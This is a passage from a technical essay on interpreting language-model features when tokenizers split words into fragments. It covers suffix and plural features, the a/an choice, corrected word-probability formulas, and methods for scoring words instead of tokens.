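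The closest evidence comes from small models that do arithmetic. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) varied the tokenizers for the problem and the answer independently. Models wrote each three-digit answer either as a unit or one digit at a time, starting with the last. The paper used simple classifiers to read the digits from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. At layer 3, models that wrote the answer as a unit encoded all three digits, while those that wrote one digit at a time encoded only the digit they were about to write.

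The output vocabulary thus changed what the model had computed at that point, as well as how a lens would display it. Words may behave differently, since Llama 2's concept heads promote a word's second fragment early. Still, the result shows a weakness in the proposed experiment. If a model that writes in fragments prepares less of a word in advance, some features of the morpheme-based model may have no counterpart in the BPE model. Pairing features would then leave out those that the tokenizer changed most.

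## Scoring whole words and morphemes instead of tokens

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can keep a model's tokenizer and change what they score, by combining a feature's effects on tokens into its effect on a word or on a morpheme such as the plural. This usually takes more than the model's weights, because most of a split word's probability depends on what the model computes after writing the first token. Researchers also have to know which unit a feature promotes, and some lists of promoted tokens don't make that clear.

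### A feature labelled "word suffixes"

Neuronpedia lists these top tokens for feature 1512 in layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B: "ly" (0.54), "ous" (0.47), "ie" (0.44), "ian", "ic" and "ary" (0.43 each), "æĢ§çļĦ" (0.42), "st" and "al" (0.41 each) and "age" (0.40). The scrambled entry decodes to 性的, an ending that forms adjectives in Chinese, as in 历史性的 ("historic") from 历史 ("history"). The feature's automatic label is "word suffixes".

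One reading is that the feature promotes derivational suffixes, such as the "-ous" in "dangerous". Another is that it promotes any token that continues an unfinished word, and that "ly" and "ous" rank high only because they continue so many words.

The Chinese ending favours the suffix reading, since it forms adjectives as "-ous", "-ic" and "-al" do but shares no letters with them. The endings "s", "ed" and "ing" also continue many English words, but they are inflectional rather than derivational, and none is in the top ten. The ten lowest tokens include "chestra", "bable" and "chedulers", which complete words like "orchestra", "probable" and "schedulers", so the feature doesn't raise all continuations equally, though the bottom of such a ranking is often noise.

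Two other details favour the continuation reading. "Ie" and "st" are marginal suffixes at best. The feature is also active on 8.3% of tokens, which seems too often for a feature about suffixes alone, because large vocabularies store most common derived words as single tokens. The page shows no text that activates the feature, so readers can't check where it fires.

One could separate the readings by amplifying the feature after a stem such as "danger" and recording every possible next token, not just the suffix. The numbers in this table are invented.

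| Next token after "danger" | Before | If the feature promotes any continuation | If it promotes suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ous | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| s | 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Other continuations | 5% | 10% | 4.7% |
| New word or punctuation | 80% | 60% | 75.8% |

"Ous" doubles under both readings, so a test that measured only "ous" could not distinguish them. But "s" doubles under the continuation reading and falls slightly under the suffix reading. The test should also include fragments that no suffix can complete, such as the "or" of "orchestra". Only a continuation feature should raise "chestra" there.

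Another check uses tokens with two roles, such as "ly", which is a suffix in "quickly" but not in "Italy". If a tokenizer splits both words before "ly", the token has the same row in the unembedding matrix in both cases, so the feature has the same direct effect on it. We can tell whether the feature distinguishes the two roles only by looking at where it fires.

### Features for number and tense

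The suffix reading assumes that a model has features for units of grammar, and there is good evidence for some of these. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and similar categories in Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B. For each category and language, they trained a classifier to detect the category from the model's middle layer. They picked the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each classifier and compared the sets across 23 languages.

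Up to half of the features overlapped between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

A feature shared this widely can't stand for a particular string, since English usually forms the plural with "-s", German often with "-en" and Turkish with "-lar" or "-ler". The classifiers show only what the model recognizes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether features change what it writes. While Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one feature to a multiple of its normal maximum. They then ran the finished translation through the unmodified model and used the classifiers to check the result.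 Changing a single feature was often enough to turn present into past or singular into plural, and it rarely affected the other categories. For some categories one feature often wasn't enough, and some outputs broke down. Features that strongly influenced a classifier also didn't always have a similar influence on the model's writing.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced the English plural from noun to verb. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "the man that the dog bites" and "the men that the dog ...", which the model has to continue with "is" or "are". They copied a feature's value at the noun from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs moved. In Gemma 2 2B, giving one plural feature its value from the singular prompt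 closed 56% of the gap in this preference between the two prompts, and the reverse change closed 26%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures for a similar feature were 46% and 69%.

Almost all the number features found at the nouns mark the plural, which suggests that the singular is the default in these models. The features are active at the noun, but they affect the choice of a verb several tokens later. A top-token list for such a feature describes only the token right after the noun, where no verb is expected, so it misses the feature's main effect on the text.

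### One morpheme, several forms

A morpheme can also have more than one form, and these forms are called allomorphs. For example, the English indefinite article is "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, investigated how a model picks the right form before it has written the next word.

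A classifier trained only on tokens like "banana" and "apple", where spelling and sound agree, learned to separate token embeddings by initial sound. It then correctly classified 41 of 41 exceptions such as "hour" and "university" in Llama 3.2 3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5 3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma 3 1B. After the classifier's direction was removed from the embeddings, a second classifier found no other direction that separated them by initial sound, so a single direction holds this information.

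To rule out memorized pairs of article and noun, they created 500 artificial tokens by sampling vectors that resemble real embeddings. They varied each vector only along the sound direction and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing the token. The models' choice between "a" and "an" shifted as they moved the vector. Similar tests worked for Korean, Turkish, Italian and French allomorphs.

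The model must therefore predict the noun before it writes the article. Kim and Lee fitted a linear map from the hidden state before the article to the final state one position later. In late layers, the noun was among the map's top five tokens about 90% of the time. Changing the earlier state along the matching sound direction flipped the article in as many as 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. They kept only examples where the model had predicted both the article and the noun correctly, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary text.

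A score for the indefinite article has to add the probabilities of "␣a" and "␣an", since a feature that only swaps one for the other changes the form but not the morpheme. A feature that promotes "apple" as an upcoming word may first raise the probability of "␣an", so a reader could easily mistake it for a feature about articles.

### Cats and voles

The tokens that a grammatical feature has to raise depend on the vocabulary. Suppose a model is continuing "She photographed two", and its vocabulary contains "␣cat", "␣cats", "␣vole" and "s", but not "␣voles". Because "␣cat" and "␣cats" are separate tokens, a plural feature should raise "␣cats" and lower "␣cat" at the next position. The word "voles" takes two tokens, and the first is "␣vole" in both the singular and the plural. The feature can therefore help only at the position after "␣vole", by raising "s" relative to the tokens that would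 begin a new word.

| Vocabulary | Token to raise for "cats" | Token to raise for "voles" |
|---|---|---|
| Both plurals whole | ␣cats, now | ␣voles, now |
| Only "␣cats" whole | ␣cats, now | s, after ␣vole |
| Both plurals split | s, after ␣cat | s, after ␣vole |

The feature has the same role in the text in all three rows, but its list of promoted tokens would consist of whole nouns in the first, a mixture in the second and little more than "s" in the third. Irregular plurals make the lists more mixed, since "␣children" may be a single token in all three vocabularies.

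The token "s" is also ambiguous. At the end of a noun it usually marks the plural, but at the end of a verb it marks the singular, as in "she upholds". Both uses share one row of the unembedding matrix, so a direction that raises "s" to produce "voles" would, by its direct effect, also raise "s" after a verb with a plural subject, where it is ungrammatical. The model has to prevent this error by activating different features after nouns and verbs, or through its later layers.

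Real lists are mixed in the same way as the example. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an SAE on the rows of Pythia-70M's unembedding matrix and found one feature for singular verbs and another for plural verbs. The 100 tokens that best match the singular feature include "delivers", "arises" and "is", and the fragments "ifies" and "sembles". These fragments could end "classifies" and "resembles", so both carry the singular ending and belong on the list. The plural list includes the Portuguese "são" and the French "sont", both meaning "are", and the Italian "hanno" ("have"). Across a hundred tokens, the verbs have almost nothing in common except grammatical number, though someone who saw only a few might think of their meanings instead.

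### The probability of a word

To score "voles" as a word, one has to combine what happens at several positions. Let $c$ be the text so far and let the word $w$ consist of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Let $B$ be the set of tokens that can follow a finished word, which includes those with a leading space, and write $p(B \mid c)$ for their total probability. Then

$$\log p(w \mid c) = \log\frac{p(s_1 \mid c)}{p(B \mid c)} + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) + \log p(B \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

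The first term is the probability of the word's first token, given that a new word starts here. The sum covers the remaining tokens, and the last term is the probability that the word then ends.

The model computes the first term from the residual stream at the end of $c$, and each later term at the position of the preceding fragment. A feature's activation directly affects only the logits at its own position, so activation at the end of $c$ directly affects only the first term.

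The invented vocabulary 2 shows how misleading the first term can be. Suppose each of the five words starts with a probability of 20%, so "␣wi" and "␣br" have 40% each and "␣vast" has 20%. We add the feature at a tenth of its earlier strength, which adds 0.2, 0 and 0.3 to the logits of "␣wi", "␣br" and "␣vast". Their probabilities become 42.2%, 34.5% and 23.3%. If the feature is no longer active at the next position, "de" and "fe" still split the probability of "␣wi" equally, and "oad" and "own" still split that of "␣br" equally.

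| Word | Before | Feature active at the first position only | Feature active at both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| wide | 20% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| broad | 20% | 17.3% | 25.2% |
| vast | 20% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| wife | 20% | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| brown | 20% | 17.3% | 9.3% |

With the feature active at both positions, the words for large extent become more likely and the other two less likely, as they should. With the feature active only at the first position, "wife" gains as much as "wide", and "broad" becomes less likely even though the feature's direction favours it.

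You can't tell from the weights which column applies. The feature may switch on again after "␣wi", or attention may carry its effect there from the previous position. Both depend on how the model processes that particular text. The decoder direction and the unembedding matrix are therefore enough to list the tokens a feature promotes, but not the words, unless every word of interest is a single token and is certain to end after that token.

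### The leading space

Many researchers leave out the last term of the formula and multiply only the probabilities of the word's tokens. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that the resulting word probabilities can add up to more than one. If a model is certain to write "␣mat" and then certain to continue with "ron", the product gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of one. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently found the same error and derived the same correction.

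The problem arises because the leading space marks where a word begins, but nothing marks where it ends. "␣Mat" could be a whole word or the start of a longer one, depending on the next token. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words generally avoid this problem. In the four-word BPE corpus, for example, "low" with its end marker was a different token from the "low" in "lower".

Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "␣mat" has a probability of 1% after "I was a", and that the next token is "ron" 90% of the time and starts a new word 8% of the time. Without the correction, "mat" gets 1% and "matron" 0.9%, so the absurd sentence looks more likely. "Matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat" without the correction, because its probability is that of "␣mat" multiplied by that of "ron". With the correction,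 "mat" drops to 0.08% and "matron" stays at about 0.9%, assuming that a new word always starts after "a" and after "matron".

The correction needs no extra run of the model, because scoring the text already produces a probability for every possible next token. Its effect was modest in the study of reading times, the field for which both papers were written. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses and found significant differences in the measurements but reached the same conclusions. Their corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly better, whereas Oh and Schuler's predicted them slightly worse on two of the same datasets. Oh and Schuler suspect that different regression methods explain the disagreement.

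The boundary could matter much more for a feature like the one labelled "word suffixes", which may act mainly on whether a word ends. In the table for "danger", the continuation reading lowered the probability that the word was complete from 80% to 60%. The corrected log probability of "danger" falls by 0.29, while the uncorrected one stays the same, as if the feature had no effect on the word. The log probability of "dangerous" rises by 0.69 with or without the correction.

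The formula also requires a definition of a word. Pimentel and Meister point out that linguists have no single accepted definition, and that the set $B$ depends on choices such as whether the "'s" in "word's" counts as a separate word. For Chinese, one would have to segment the text into words first.

A model can also spell the same word with different tokens. "Probability" might normally be ␣prob|ability, but the model also gives some probability to writing it letter by letter. An exact score for a word adds up the probabilities of all its possible splits. Unusual splits should contribute little in ordinary text because they were rare in training, but amplifying a feature that promotes fragments could make them more common.

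### Grouping tokens

Grouping related tokens is the least compute-intensive way to score larger units. Grouping by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, would reduce the ten top tokens of the "documentation links" feature to four words and free six places on the list. This removes the confound of spelling variants without running the model, but it doesn't help with "oad", which belongs to no lemma.

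Grouping by morpheme is harder, and Solinsky and Pakhomov describe the tokenizer as the main obstacle. They wanted one number for how strongly a model prefers singular verbs. Pythia has single tokens for "go" and "goes", but it splits "upholds" into up|holds while keeping "uphold" whole. They excluded every verb with a split form, because calculating the probabilities of split forms for hundreds of verbs would have taken too much compute. They also excluded capitalized forms and forms without a leading space, since few verbs have the full set, and words such as "houses", which can be a noun or a verb. This left 367 pairs of verb forms.

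For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, such as $\ln(p(\text{is})/p(\text{are}))$, and combined the results. Without the logarithm, "is", "has" and "does" would have dominated the result. They also gave unlikely verbs less weight, because the ratios for those verbs are unreliable. For example, the correct verb after "The dogs that the cat sees" is plural, but Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" only 0.00005.

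A weights-only version of this measure is possible for the plural of nouns. With $w_+$ and $w_-$ for the unembedding rows of a plural and its singular, a feature's score is

$$\text{plural score} = \operatorname{avg}\left((w_+ - w_-)\cdot \text{norm}(d_i)\right)$$

averaged over many nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found 1,700 suitable noun pairs in Pythia's vocabulary. If a feature about animals raises "␣cat" and "␣cats" by 3 each, the pair contributes 0. If a plural feature raises "␣cats" by 2 and lowers "␣cat" by 2, it contributes 4. The word's meaning cancels, and what remains is the contrast in number.

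The method finds only the categories for which someone has drawn up pairs, a limit it shares with token set enrichment. It also leaves out split words like "voles", for which the tokenizer matters most. Solinsky and Pakhomov noticed that Pythia seems to use the same features to write the last token of a split singular verb as it does to write a single-token one. If that holds generally, single-token pairs could stand in for split words at the last token. They did not find out how the model chooses the earlier tokens.

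### Running the model through whole words

Applying the full formula makes it possible to include split words again. One runs the model on each candidate word in several contexts, with and without the feature amplified, and compares the two log probabilities. For 10,000 words in 100 contexts, this requires scoring two million continuations per feature. Words that begin with the same fragment can share some of the computation, but the method still isn't practical for the millions of features on a public website.

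Searching a dictionary for words that contain the top fragments would shorten the list of candidates. For "oad", the search would find "broad", "road" and "toad", and the model would have to score only these. The search misses a word if all its fragments are low on the token list, and it adds many irrelevant words for short fragments such as "s".

The result also depends on where one amplifies the feature. Forcing it on at every position may exaggerate its effect on later fragments, where it might normally be inactive. Forcing it on only at the first position produces the distorted middle column of the table for "wide" and "broad", unless the model itself carries the effect forward. Increasing the feature's activity only where it already fires would be closer to its normal role, but this requires contexts in which it fires.

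### Measuring the text a feature produces

A third option is to let the model write with the feature amplified and examine the result. This needs no list of candidates, and "broad" appears in the finished text as a whole word even if the model wrote it in several tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such text to test descriptions of features. They gave the model three short openings, such as "I think", and had it write up to 25 tokens at four strengths, two of them negative. They set each strength by how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities, because too strong a setting makes the text degenerate. Stronger settings left the scores about the same but made the text worse.

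This procedure yields only 12 short texts per feature, and the six from positive amplification total about 150 tokens. If a feature raises a word's frequency from one in 1,000 tokens to one in 100, the word should appear only once or twice in those six texts, too seldom to distinguish the increase from chance. A judge model can still recognize a theme that many different words share, but counting individual words would take far more text.

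Gur-Arieh and colleagues based their descriptions on tokens instead. Besides the ordinary top-token list, they tried TokenChange, which runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, amplifies the feature, and averages the change in every token's logit. This includes effects through later layers, which the direct effect leaves out. Both methods list tokens, so both include the vocabulary's word fragments. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2, the judge matched TokenChange descriptions to the right text in 54.9% of cases and top-token descriptions in 56.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Descriptions that combined output data with activating text did better, at about 66%.

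The combination helps in one of the paper's examples, where a feature fires on text about business competition and its output side is about war. A reader needs both to infer "trade war" and "bidding war", phrases that neither list contains.

By published estimates, the output-based methods need less compute than collecting activating text, but the estimate for TokenChange looks too low. For all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward layers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations for collecting activating text, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for the top-token lists and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange. By the same method of counting, running the model once on TokenChange's 1,024 tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations, so the estimate covers only about eight runs. But each neuron needs at least one run of its own. For roughly 240,000 neurons, the total would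 be about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, some 75 times the estimate for collecting activating text, which one pass can do for all neurons at once. Generating text for each feature also requires separate runs for each one.

Grammatical features suit this approach better than rare words do, because every sentence contains nouns and verbs to count. Brinkmann and colleagues in effect did this by having classifiers judge the translations. A standard grammatical tagger could count plurals in the same way, whether the model wrote "cats" in one token or "voles" in two. The amplification strength also has to be chosen carefully here, since the team had to adjust it for each category and language. Amplifying the suffix feature at every position would probably produce nonsense, because it would promote endings even after complete words.

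Amplified text can also suggest a role the feature doesn't normally have. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set its value at the end of prompts like "The men that the dog bites". In unaltered runs, its value there followed the number of the nearer noun, "dog", not the subject, "men". The feature could produce the right verb form, but the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject. So they also required a feature's normal values to differ clearly between singular and plural subjects, a check that needs only ordinary text.
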